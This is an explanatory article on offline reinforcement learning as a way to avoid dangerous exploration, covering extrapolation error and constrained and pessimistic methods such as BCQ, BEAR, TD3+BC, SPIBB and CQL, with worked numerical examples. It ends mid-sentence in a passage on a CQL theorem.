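# Offline reinforcement learning as a way to avoid risky exploration

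## Exploration, logged data and the question of risk

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system (the agent) learns to make a series of decisions from the rewards that follow them. The agent usually learns by trial and error, acting, observing the result and adjusting its behaviour. Offline reinforcement learning instead trains the agent on a fixed record of decisions that people or other machines have already made, such as the treatment histories of hospital patients. The approach appeals most where a wrong action can injure someone or destroy equipment, because the agent takes no actions in the world until training is over. The trained agent will eventually have to act, though, and researchers disagree about how much of the danger the approach removes and how much it only delays.

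### States, actions and values

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new state, which depends only on the old state and the action. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example. The agent gets information about the state from the patient's symptoms and test results, and its actions are diagnostic tests and treatments. A designer might choose a reward that reflects the patient's health.

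A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the largest expected return. The return is the sum of all the rewards the agent collects, with a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. Prescribing a drug that relieves pain today but damages the liver over the following year can produce a high immediate reward but a low return.

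Many algorithms work by estimating Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state, $Q(s,a)$, is the total future reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows a given policy. An agent that knew the Q-values of the best possible policy would have an easy job, since it could simply pick the action with the highest value in each state. To learn these values, it uses a relation from the work of the mathematician Richard Bellman in the 1950s. Suppose that action $a$ in state $s$ brought reward $r$ and led to state $s'$. The Bellman update is then

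$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. If the reward is 2, the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the agent currently values the best next action at 10, the new estimate is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. The same action can have different outcomes, so in practice the agent averages over many such steps. Each update builds one estimate from another, but the estimates would converge on a single correct answer from any starting point if the agent could apply the update exactly and repeatedly to every action in every state.

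### Why a learner has to try things

The Bellman update takes the maximum over every action available in the next state, including actions the agent has never tried. An online agent, which acts while it learns, learns about these actions by trying them. In the simplest scheme, epsilon-greedy exploration, the agent usually chooses the action that currently looks best, but with some small probability it chooses a random one. Without exploration, it could settle early on a mediocre action and never find a better one.

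In a video game, a bad exploratory action may lose a few points. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) explains why exploration can be much more dangerous elsewhere. A robot helicopter may fly into the ground, and a badly chosen action may destroy the agent or leave it in a state from which it cannot recover. The paper lists safe exploration among five practical problems that could lead to accidents with AI systems. Its running example is an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Even with a correct objective, the robot can do damage because it does not yet know what its actions lead to. The chance of such harm is called exploration risk.

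Common exploration methods do nothing to limit this risk. Epsilon-greedy explores by picking actions at random, while other methods seek out untried actions because they assume these are good until proven otherwise. Amodei and colleagues suspected that more sophisticated schemes could be worse, since an agent that pursues a bad plan over many steps can do more harm than one that makes an occasional random move. Engineers can program in safeguards, such as a rule that makes the helicopter climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. This works as long as the designers can anticipate everything that might go wrong, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid.

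"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes several alternatives, including exploring in simulators, confining the agent to situations from which it can recover, and asking a human to check risky actions. Another, which is close to offline learning, is to give the agent expert demonstrations of near-optimal behaviour, in which case "we may be able to avoid the need for exploration altogether". The paper also gives the example of a person who wants to learn about tigers and could buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. Offline reinforcement learning is like choosing the book, because the agent learns from recorded data instead of by acting in the environment.

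Distributional shift also matters when choosing between exploration and logged data. A system that meets inputs unlike its training data may perform badly and, worse, do so with full confidence. An agent that trains only on logged data avoids dangerous exploration during training, but it becomes more exposed to distributional shift because it has not been able to test its estimates in the environment.

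### Online, off-policy and offline learning

Levine and colleagues distinguish three kinds of reinforcement learning by where the training data come from. In strictly online learning, the current policy collects data, the algorithm updates the policy, and the updated policy collects new data. In off-policy learning, the agent stores its past steps in a buffer and learns from both old and new ones, but it keeps acting and adding to the buffer. In offline learning, the algorithm receives a dataset produced by some behaviour policy, which may be a person, a machine or an unknown mixture of the two. The algorithm cannot add to this dataset, and the new policy acts only after training has finished. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) makes the same distinction between online and offline methods, and notes that an online learner's environment may be a simulator, where a crash harms nobody.

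Q-learning, an off-policy method, often fails when it is run offline, even though the change to a standard program is small. One fills the buffer with logged data and sets the number of new steps to zero. Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022) explain in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the designers of off-policy methods assumed further interaction would correct the agent's mistakes. If an online agent overrates an action, it soon takes that action, and the poor outcome lowers the estimate. An offline agent cannot use new outcomes to correct its extrapolation error, which is the error in Q-values for states and actions that the data do not cover.

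Behaviour cloning is a simpler use of the same log. It uses ordinary supervised learning to train a policy to copy the action the behaviour policy took in each state. Offline reinforcement learning aims to do better than the behaviour it learns from. It can pick out the good decisions in a mixed record and join parts of different sequences into one that nobody has carried out in full. Levine and colleagues imagine a cooking robot that has made one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers, and could then make one with onions and carrots without new practice.

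Earlier papers on offline reinforcement learning called it batch reinforcement learning. Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005) formulated the problem in a still recognizable form in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner receives a set of four-tuples (state, action, reward, next state) and must find a policy as close as possible to the optimal one. They make no particular assumption about how the four-tuples were generated.

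Fitted Q-iteration, the algorithm used by Ernst and colleagues, turns the Bellman update into a series of prediction problems. In the first round, a regression method, in their case an ensemble of decision trees, learns to predict the immediate reward from the state and the action. In the second round, the program sets the target for each logged step to the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, as predicted by the first-round model, and fits the model again. Each further round extends the horizon by one step, so after $N$ rounds the model estimates the return over $N$ steps. Ernst and colleagues had described the procedure in an earlier paper, but the name first appeared in the 2005 article.

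The article also shows that if no reward exceeds $B$ in size, stopping after $N$ rounds lowers expected return by at most $2\gamma^N B/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma$ at 0.9 and $B$ at 1, the loss after 100 rounds is at most about 0.005. But the bound holds only if the Q-values in each round are exact, so it leaves out any error from gaps in the log, which is the error that matters for safety.

The word "batch" caused some confusion because it can also describe a learner that processes one block of data, updates its policy and then gathers another block, so Levine and colleagues chose "offline" instead. Prudencio and colleagues date the surge of interest in offline reinforcement learning to late 2018, when a method that restricts the agent to actions resembling those in the logged data began to attract attention.

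### Four stages at which harm can occur

Offline learning is meant to avoid risky exploration during training, which is one part of a longer process. Harm can occur at four points in that process, or at three if the developers do not resume learning later.

1. Collecting the log. Somebody or something took every action in the dataset, and whatever harm those actions did has already happened. When the log is a by-product of ordinary work, as with hospital records, learning from it adds no new danger at this stage. Ordinary work may leave out much of what a learner needs, however, and a developer who wants richer data may send an agent out to get it. *The Challenges of Exploration for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that collecting informative data is just as critical as learning from them, and evaluates agents that do so out of "curiosity", which means that they head for situations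 they cannot yet predict. On a physical machine, an agent of this kind would run the full exploration risk before offline training had even begun.

2. Offline training. The algorithm computes on stored data and no action reaches the world, so nothing can go wrong physically. The mistaken estimates that cause trouble later do form here.

3. Online fine-tuning. Developers may let the trained policy continue to learn from new interaction. Prudencio and colleagues expect such a policy to be a safer starting point than a random one, which is plausible, although the agent is once more learning from its own mistakes. *Escaping Offline Pessimism* (2026) warns that overriding the caution of an offline policy to force standard exploration "immediately reintroduces the risk of real-world catastrophes".

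4. Deployment. The policy now makes decisions that count, often with no further learning. Harm can occur when it reaches states, or chooses actions, that the log hardly contains.

### Removed or postponed?

Those who see offline learning as a real gain in safety can point out that it spares an agent from having to act when it knows least, as an online agent must. Levine and colleagues rule out treating patients with a partially trained policy, and conclude that offline learning might be the only viable way to use reinforcement learning in such settings. *Escaping Offline Pessimism* points out that researchers can also test and adjust a policy trained offline before deploying it. Keeping the policy fixed after that prevents it from changing in unpredictable ways. Designers can also keep the policy close to what the logged data support, which has been the dominant principle in the field.

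The opposing view is that offline learning only postpones the dangerous first trial. As Levine and colleagues themselves stress, a learned policy can outperform the logged behaviour only by acting differently, so offline learning amounts to answering "what if" questions. Nobody finds out that an answer is wrong until the policy acts on it. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that an offline policy still faces the real environment once it is in use, and that gaps in the data then show up as small errors that compound.

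A theoretical result from 2011, which Levine and colleagues reproduce, indicates how badly errors can compound. Suppose the log gives the correct action for every state in it, which is unlikely in practice, and a cloned policy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ on states like those in the log. The best available guarantee on the number of mistakes over a task of $H$ steps is proportional to $H^2\varepsilon$ rather than $H\varepsilon$, because a single mistake can take the policy into unfamiliar states, where its accuracy no longer holds and it may go on making mistakes until the task ends. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, $H\varepsilon$ is 0.1 mistakes and $H^2\varepsilon$ is 10. The guarantee improves to $H\varepsilon$ if the learner can run its policy and have an expert label the states it reaches, but offline learning rules out this interaction. The result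 describes a worst case, and real policies may do much better, but in 2026 Ni and colleagues still described the problem as a practical bottleneck.

As a remedy, they argue that when a policy will keep improving after training, offline learning should preserve its ability to try uncertain actions and correct itself, because an action that training has all but ruled out is hard to recover later. This would deliberately leave some exploration until after deployment. They accept that strict conservatism suits high-stakes settings and maintain that an adaptive policy can also be risk-averse. However, theirs is a position paper, and they acknowledge that work on adaptability has mostly used simple bandit-like problems or illustrative changes to existing tasks, which is weak evidence for letting a policy explore in a hospital.

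The two camps' views overlap. *Learning Multimodal One-step Flow Policy via Value-weighted Optimal Transport* (2026), which introduces a new offline algorithm, states that fixed datasets may reduce the need for unsafe exploration, but also that the resulting policy may behave poorly outside the data. For safety-critical uses, it recommends dataset audits, safety constraints and monitoring for unfamiliar situations. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how far a policy must depart from the logged data to be useful. A policy that mostly recombines familiar steps, like the cooking robot's, takes few actions that are missing from the data, but one that prescribes a drug dose no doctor in the records ever tried would in effect test that dose on the patient.

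Such an experiment differs from online exploration in ways that both reduce and add risk. It comes after training and whatever checks the developers can make, so it should involve far fewer blind attempts. But an online agent that overrates an action can learn from the first bad result, whereas a fixed policy will repeat the mistake every time the situation recurs until somebody notices.

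## Why ordinary Q-learning fails on a fixed log, and the batch-constrained answer

A fixed policy repeats its mistakes, so the safety of offline learning depends heavily on how accurate the Q-values are before deployment. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) ran a standard off-policy algorithm offline on simulated robots and found that it failed badly, even with a million steps of expert behaviour to learn from. The paper also introduced batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which restricts the agent to actions that resemble those in the log.

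### Three logs from a hopping robot

The experiments used Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), a relative of Q-learning for continuous actions, such as the force a motor applies. The Bellman update requires the maximum Q-value over all actions, and a program can't check infinitely many forces one by one, so DDPG trains two neural networks. The critic estimates Q-values, and the actor learns to output the action with the highest estimate. The main task was Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot must hop forward without falling.

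Fujimoto and colleagues set up three tests. In each, one DDPG agent (the behaviour agent) collected the data, and a second agent learned from the data without acting.

- Final buffer: the behaviour agent trained for a million steps with a lot of random noise added to its actions. The second agent then learned from everything the first had experienced, which covered a wide range of states and actions.
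- Concurrent: both agents learned side by side for a million steps from the same growing record, but only the behaviour agent chose actions.
- Imitation: a fully trained agent acted as the expert for a million steps, and the second agent learned from this record of skilled hopping.

The offline agent did much worse than the behaviour agent in all three tests, and its Q-values were unstable or grew without limit. The concurrent test is the most surprising because the two agents ran the same algorithm on the same data, yet their performance differed widely in every trial. They started with different random policies, and only the behaviour agent could observe the results of its own actions. In the imitation test, the offline agent learned only from good examples, but it soon switched to actions the expert never took because its critic overestimated their value. Behaviour cloning did better on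 that log than any method that used Q-values.

More data of the same kind does not help. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, trained a different algorithm on expert logs of several sizes from a simulated running robot. The policy's actual returns were negative while its Q-values became enormous, and a larger log did not close the gap between them. The failure resembles overfitting, which extra data normally reduces, but more recordings of an expert show the same actions again and provide no information about other actions.

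### Where the wrong values come from

Fujimoto and colleagues trace extrapolation error to three related causes. The simplest is absent data. A neural network outputs a Q-value for any action, and that value can be arbitrarily wrong if the log has no similar records. The second cause is model bias. When an action can have several outcomes, a few records give a distorted picture of how likely each outcome is. The third is training mismatch, which can arise even when there are enough records. The network fits the most common situations in the log most closely, so its estimates may be poor for situations that a new policy would often lead to. Giving records of those situations more weight in training helps only if the log contains them.

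The maximum in the Bellman update makes all of this worse. Errors in the estimates can go in either direction, and a search for the highest Q-value tends to find those that are too high. The error then passes into the value of the earlier action, which the log may cover perfectly well. Kumar and colleagues write this as

$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}\left[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\right]$$

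where $\zeta_k$ is the total error after $k$ rounds of updating and $\delta_k$ is the new error from the latest round. If each round adds an error of the same size and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the total can grow to 100 times that size.

Methods that don't use neural networks can fail in the same way. Fujimoto and colleagues construct a problem with two states and two actions, in which the agent earns 1 for taking action $a_1$ in state $s_0$ and nothing otherwise. The log holds two records of optimal play, one in which the agent takes $a_1$ in $s_0$ and moves to $s_1$, and one in which it takes $a_0$ in $s_1$ and moves back to $s_0$. An older technique, kernel-based reinforcement learning, estimates an action's value by averaging over records of the same action in similar states. With one record per action, it must give $a_1$ the same value in both states. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, that value is about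 5.26, against 4.74 for $a_0$, so the agent chooses $a_1$ in $s_1$ as well and earns nothing there.

### A machine with three settings

Suppose that an operator has run a machine 100 times, each time at one of three settings, and has recorded the reward.

| Setting | Uses in the log | Average logged reward | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 49 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Medium | 50 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
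| High | 1 | 0.9 | −1.28 |

The high setting gives a reward of 0.9 four times in five and −10 otherwise, when the machine breaks down, so the true average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.28. The log is typical, because a single trial of the high setting will show no breakdown 80% of the time.

An algorithm that picks the setting with the highest estimated value will choose high. Its total reward over the next 100 uses would then average −128, compared with 60 at medium. The mistake also affects earlier decisions. Suppose an earlier step gives no reward and always leads to this machine, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The step is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 if the operator then uses the best setting, but the Bellman update puts it at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Thousands of records of the earlier step would not correct this, because the error comes from the later choice of setting.

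An online learner with the same log would also start by choosing high. But it would keep recording results, and the first breakdown would almost certainly pull the average for high below 0.6. Only a run of at least 36 good results beforehand could prevent that. The learner would then return to medium after that one breakdown. Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimates can even be useful online, since they lead the agent to collect data where its knowledge is poor. An offline learner records no new results, so it can't correct its overestimate, and under its policy the machine will break down about once in every five uses.

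### How BCQ works

Q-values are reliable only where the log has data, so BCQ tries to keep the policy there.

1. A generative model learns which actions are typical in each state. BCQ uses a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. One compresses a logged action into a short code, and the other reconstructs the action from the code and the state. After training, the second network can turn random codes into new actions that resemble the logged ones.
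2. For each logged step, the model proposes ten candidate actions for the next state.
3. A further network adjusts each candidate slightly, by at most an amount $\Phi$, to raise its Q-value. This gives the agent access to nearby actions without having to generate a huge number of candidates.
4. Two Q-networks score every candidate. The networks tend to disagree where data are scarce, so BCQ gives the lower score a weight of 0.75 and the higher score a weight of 0.25.
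5. The best combined score replaces the ordinary maximum in the Bellman update, and both Q-networks train towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{i}\left[0.75 \min_{j=1,2} Q_j(s',a_i) + 0.25 \max_{j=1,2} Q_j(s',a_i)\right]$$

where $a_1, \dots, a_{10}$ are the adjusted candidates. When the finished policy has to act, it again generates ten candidates, adjusts them and takes the one that the first Q-network scores highest.

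The number of candidates and the size of $\Phi$ determine how far the policy can move from the log. BCQ is behaviour cloning when it has one candidate and no adjustment, and it becomes ordinary Q-learning as the number of candidates and the allowed adjustment grow without limit. Fujimoto and colleagues found that, on the expert log, performance fell and the Q-values became less stable as they increased $\Phi$.

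They also prove a guarantee for a simpler version of the method, which keeps a table of Q-values for each state-action pair. Its Bellman update takes the maximum only over actions that the log contains in the next state. The problem must be finite and deterministic, meaning that an action in a given state always has the same result. The log must also be coherent, meaning that every next state in it is also the start of another record, unless the task ends there. Under these conditions, and with standard assumptions about the learning rate and sampling, the method finds the best policy that uses only logged state-action pairs. From any state in the log, this policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy.

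The proof depends on determinism, because one record of an action is then enough to know its result. The machine with three settings is not deterministic, so the guarantee does not cover it. The high setting appears in the log, so the tabular version would allow it, estimate its value from the single reward of 0.9, and choose it. The generative model only partly protects against this. If it reproduced the log's frequencies exactly, it would propose high 1% of the time, and high would be among the ten candidates in nearly one decision out of ten. Fujimoto and colleagues limit the random codes to a narrow range, which should make such proposals less common.

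Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, adapted BCQ to problems with a short list of possible actions, and this version does exclude the high setting. The generative model estimates how likely the behaviour policy is to take each action, $G(a \mid s)$. The agent may consider an action only if

$$\frac{G(a \mid s)}{\max_{\hat a} G(\hat a \mid s)} > \tau$$

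with the threshold $\tau$ at 0.3 in their experiments. Medium is the most frequent setting, so its ratio is 1. The ratio for low is 49/50, or 0.98, and the ratio for high is 1/50, or 0.02. Only low and medium remain, and the agent chooses medium because it has the higher value.

The threshold works here because the rare action happens to be the dangerous one. If the high setting had always given a reward of 0.9, BCQ would have excluded the best setting. The ratio also does not measure how much evidence the log contains. A log of a million records with the same proportions would include 10,000 uses of the high setting, enough to estimate its average reward well, but the rule would still exclude it. In a log with one record of each setting, all three would pass.

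In the robot experiments, BCQ had stable Q-values and matched or beat the behaviour policy on every log. It clearly outperformed the demonstrator on a log from an expert that took random actions 30% of the time and added noise to the rest. Fujimoto and colleagues also tried a more direct approach in which several Q-networks estimate the same values and the policy prefers actions on which they agree. This stabilized the values but did not keep the agent to the expert's actions. With slightly different settings, BCQ's Q-values on one task sometimes became unstable after 750,000 rounds of training, but the policy still performed fairly well because it stayed close to the logged actions.

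### Looser and simpler constraints

Staying close to the log limits the agent when the log is mediocre. A policy that copied the operator's frequencies would run the machine at low about half the time and earn 0.53 per use, even though the log contains ample evidence that medium is better. Kumar and colleagues criticize BCQ for this and propose bootstrapping error accumulation reduction (BEAR), which tries to constrain only the policy's support, the set of actions it may take. BEAR allows any action that the behaviour policy takes with more than some minimum probability, and doesn't limit how often the new policy takes it. With a minimum of 5%, BEAR's principle would rule out high and let the agent choose medium every time. The discrete version of BCQ has much the same effect, so the criticism applies mainly to the original version.

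Checking the support is harder for continuous actions, because the algorithm does not know the behaviour policy's probabilities. BEAR draws a few actions from the new policy and a few from a model of the logged behaviour, and measures how much the two sets differ using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. It trains the policy to maximise Q-values while keeping the average discrepancy below 0.05. Four or five samples worked slightly better than ten. Kumar and colleagues explain that with few samples the statistic depends mostly on whether the actions lie in the same region, and less on how often each one occurs.

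On a million steps from a partly trained policy, BEAR beat both BCQ and an unconstrained algorithm by wide margins, while BCQ often scored about the same as behaviour cloning. On data from a random policy, BCQ did poorly and the unconstrained algorithm often did well. Random behaviour tries every action equally often, so few actions are out of distribution. BEAR's performance sometimes declined when training went on too long, and Kumar and colleagues suggest looking for a rule that would stop training in time. In a simulator one can watch the score to decide when to stop, but on a real machine, measuring the score would mean running the unfinished policy.

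Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the generative model altogether. Their method, TD3+BC, takes TD3, an improved version of DDPG that uses the lower of two critic estimates, and adds a behaviour cloning (BC) term to the objective of the actor:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\left[\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2\right], \qquad \lambda = \frac{\alpha}{\text{average of } |Q(s,a)| \text{ over the log}}$$

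The first part of the objective rewards actions with high Q-values, and the second penalizes the squared distance from the logged action. Dividing by the average size of the Q-values keeps the balance between the two parts similar whether a task's rewards are large or small. Fujimoto and Gu set $\alpha$ to 2.5. The only other change is to rescale each feature of the state to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

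In the three-setting machine, the policy's choice depends on $\alpha$. Suppose the low, medium and high settings are −1, 0 and 1 on a dial, and the policy must choose one of them. The average squared distance from the logged settings is 0.50 for medium and 2.46 for high. The average Q-value over the log is 0.554, so with $\alpha$ at 2.5, $\lambda$ is 2.5/0.554, or about 4.5. Medium then scores 4.5 × 0.6 − 0.50 ≈ 2.2 and high scores 4.5 × 0.9 − 2.46 ≈ 1.6, so the policy chooses medium. With $\alpha$ at 4, medium scores about 3.8 and high about 4.0, so the policy chooses high, which breaks the machine. The imitation term also penalizes distance on the dial rather than lack of evidence, so it would hardly discourage a dangerous setting right next to a common one.

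Fujimoto and Gu likewise found that performance began to fall on some tasks with $\alpha$ at 4, and on some with $\alpha$ at 1, where imitation dominates. At 2.5, TD3+BC did about as well as the best existing methods on D4RL, a public collection of logs for testing offline algorithms. Its scores on 15 robot datasets totalled 979, compared with 595 for behaviour cloning and 764 for conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the value of poorly known actions. CQL's developers had published a higher figure for their method. TD3+BC took 39 minutes to train, while CQL took over four hours. On random data, however, the imitation term pulled the policy towards random actions, and TD3+BC scored only 10 on one task where the best method scored 32.

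Researchers still use TD3+BC as a point of comparison. *Expert or not?* (2025) reports that it has performed well on a variety of tasks, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it as a simple and strong baseline.

Simplicity also matters for safety. Fujimoto and Gu removed several minor programming adjustments from CQL and another leading method, and performance dropped sharply on many tasks. They suspected the developers had chosen these adjustments with the test tasks in mind. Someone training a policy for a hospital cannot tune it by trial and error on patients, so a method that needs careful tuning may do much worse there than in its published results.

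### Falling back on the old policy

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) uses the existing policy for actions that have too little data, rather than forbidding them. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) had in mind cases where a bad policy could do damage for a long time, such as systems that run on many devices and are hard to update, or treatments whose results take years to appear. They call a new policy safe if it is very likely to perform at least about as well as the existing one, which they call the baseline.

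SPIBB counts how often each action occurs in each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy takes that action as often as the baseline did. It gives all the remaining probability to the best of the actions that meet the threshold. With a threshold of 10 uses, the new policy for the machine would keep the high setting at 1% and move the other 99% to medium. The true average reward would rise from 0.53 to 0.58. The machine would still break down about once in 500 uses, because this definition of safety only rules out policies that do worse overall than the baseline. It allows the risks that the baseline already took.

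Unlike BCQ's guarantee, SPIBB's holds when actions have uncertain outcomes, but the threshold needed for a strong guarantee can be enormous. Laroche and colleagues start from the number of records per state-action pair that would make even unconstrained optimization safe:

$$N = \frac{8V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\log\frac{2\,|X|\,|A|\,2^{|X|}}{\delta}$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, $\zeta$ is the acceptable loss, $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and $|X|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. For a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves, $\gamma = 0.95$, $V_{\max} = 1$, $\zeta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula requires about 8.2 million records of each move in each square. SPIBB does not need that much data everywhere, because it can fall back on the baseline. It also lets the user set the threshold, but if the threshold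 is far below the theoretical number, the formal bound becomes too loose to be useful and the evidence for safety has to come from experiments.

In those experiments, Laroche and colleagues generated a random log from a small simulated problem, trained a policy on it and measured the policy's true performance, repeating this 100,000 times. They compared methods by their average result and by the average of the worst 1% of runs, and SPIBB did better than existing methods on both. A relaxed variant, which may reduce the use of a poorly known action but not increase it, loses the formal guarantee, but it was safer than the original in most of the tests. If the one logged use of the high setting had ended in a breakdown, the relaxed variant would have dropped that setting, whereas the original would have kept using it 1% of the time.

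SPIBB also assumes that the developer knows the baseline policy, which is rarely true when the log comes from doctors or farmers. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) estimates the baseline from the log instead. It proves that a guarantee still holds, and reports little loss of performance in tests. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the strict threshold with a limit on how much the policy can change from the baseline, which tightens as uncertainty grows. The policy can then take some risk on less familiar actions and remain provably safe.

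### Doing better than the log

A method that only matches the old policy is of limited use, so Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues tested whether algorithms could improve on it in nine Atari video games. The log for each game contained 10 million steps from one partly trained deep Q-network (DQN), a standard form of Q-learning that uses a neural network. The researchers used a single policy because real systems usually run the same policy for a fixed period. To add some variety, the DQN took a random action 20% of the time in most episodes.

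Even the best of three unconstrained algorithms generally scored below the behaviour policy with its random moves included. KL-control, an earlier batch method that penalizes departures from the logged behaviour, often started well and then collapsed. The discrete version of BCQ did best in all nine games, but in most of them it only matched the behaviour policy with the random moves removed. The paper concludes that BCQ achieved something closer to robust imitation than to real improvement. The comparison did not include BEAR or SPIBB.

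Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019), in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion on the same kind of games. Their log held 50 million steps per game, recorded throughout a DQN's training, from its first random moves to its final skilled play. They trained agents on this log without any constraint. QR-DQN, which estimates the spread of possible returns as well as the average, beat the fully trained DQN in 45 of 60 games. Another algorithm, which trains many Q-value estimates and mixes them at random, did so in 49. The original DQN algorithm, trained offline, did so in only 17, although a different optimization method raised this to 41.

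The logs probably account for much of the difference. Agarwal and colleagues credit their results to the size and variety of the data as well as the choice of algorithm, and Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues agree that the unconstrained methods depend on such data. Variety is not always enough, since DDPG failed on the mixed final-buffer log from Hopper, but that log was 50 times smaller and the actions were continuous. The source of the variety matters more for safety, because it includes the mistakes an agent makes while learning a game from scratch. Those mistakes are harmless in a video game, but collecting the same kind of log in a hospital or a power plant would require dangerous exploration. Records of competent work are much safer to gather, but unconstrained Q-learning tends to fail on them.

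Average scores also don't show how much a policy's performance varies after training. Fujimoto and Gu ran each finished policy for ten episodes and looked at the worst one. Policies trained online with TD3 performed about equally well every time, while every offline method they tested, including their own TD3+BC, had episodes far below its average. TD3+BC always takes the same action in a given state, so random choices by the policy cannot explain its bad episodes. Fujimoto and Gu suspected that the policies were reaching states that the log did not cover. Performance also fluctuated late in training, so the quality of the final policy depended partly on when training happened to stop. An online developer who gets a bad policy can return to an earlier version or train for longer, but an offline developer has to commit to one policy before seeing it act. Fujimoto and Gu could not fix the problem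 and questioned whether offline learning was effective enough for safety-critical uses.

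## Lowering the value of poorly known actions: conservative Q-learning and pessimistic models

BCQ and its relatives limit which actions a policy may take. Another approach, called pessimism, allows any action but lowers the estimated value of actions that the log covers poorly, so the policy is less likely to choose them. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known example, conservative Q-learning (CQL). CQL needs no model of the behaviour policy and adds about 20 lines of code to a standard algorithm.

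### A penalty on the Q-values

Ordinary Q-learning on a log minimizes the Bellman error, which is the squared difference between the current estimate $Q(s,a)$ and the Bellman target $y(s,a)$, the reward plus the discounted value of what follows. CQL adds two terms. The first pushes down the Q-values of actions drawn from a chosen distribution $\mu$, which normally favours the actions that currently look best. The second pushes up the Q-values of logged actions:

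$$\min_Q\; \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\hat\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the log, $\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)$ is the share of the records of state $s$ in which the behaviour policy took action $a$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

If the program stores a separate Q-value for every state-action pair, the solution follows from a line of calculus. For one action in one state, the derivative of the objective is $\alpha(\mu-\hat\pi_\beta) + \hat\pi_\beta(Q-y)$. Setting this to zero and dividing by $\hat\pi_\beta$ gives

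$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)} - 1\right)$$

An action loses value if $\mu$ takes it more often than the behaviour policy did, and gains value if less often. The loss can be very large for a rare action, because the formula divides by the action's logged frequency.

On the machine with three settings, the high setting looked best after a single lucky use. No decisions follow the choice of setting, so the Bellman target is the average logged reward. The values below are for $\alpha = 0.05$ and a $\mu$ that puts all its probability on the high setting.

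| Setting | Share of the log | Bellman target | Correction | CQL value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.49 | 0.5 | +0.05 | 0.55 |
| Medium | 0.50 | 0.6 | +0.05 | 0.65 |
| High | 0.01 | 0.9 | −4.95 | −4.05 |

The agent now chooses medium. But $\mu$ is meant to favor the actions with the highest estimated values. If it moved entirely to medium in the next round, high would lose its penalty and return to 0.95, while medium would fall to 0.55, and the agent would switch back to high. The main version of CQL avoids this by spreading $\mu$ over all actions in proportion to $\exp(Q)$. On this log, the values then settle at about 0.51 for low, 0.61 for medium and −0.09 for high, so medium keeps the highest value. The theory behind CQL also requires the policy to change slowly from one round to the next.

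### What the lower bound guarantees

Kumar and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the penalty produces a lower bound on the true values. Their Theorem 3.1 covers a simpler version of CQL that only pushes values down. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its Q-value for every action in every logged state is no higher than the true one. The theorem requires $\mu$ to put weight only on actions that the log contains in that state (the support condition). If an action had no records, nothing in the table would oppose the downward push, and its value would fall without limit. The theorem also requires $\alpha$ to be large enough to outweigh the sampling error, the gap between the averages in the log and the true averages. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so a larger log allows a smaller $\alpha$.

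Theorem 3.2 covers the full objective when $\mu$ equals the policy $\pi$ that the algorithm is evaluating. With the same probability, the estimated value $\hat V^\pi$ of the policy in each logged state satisfies

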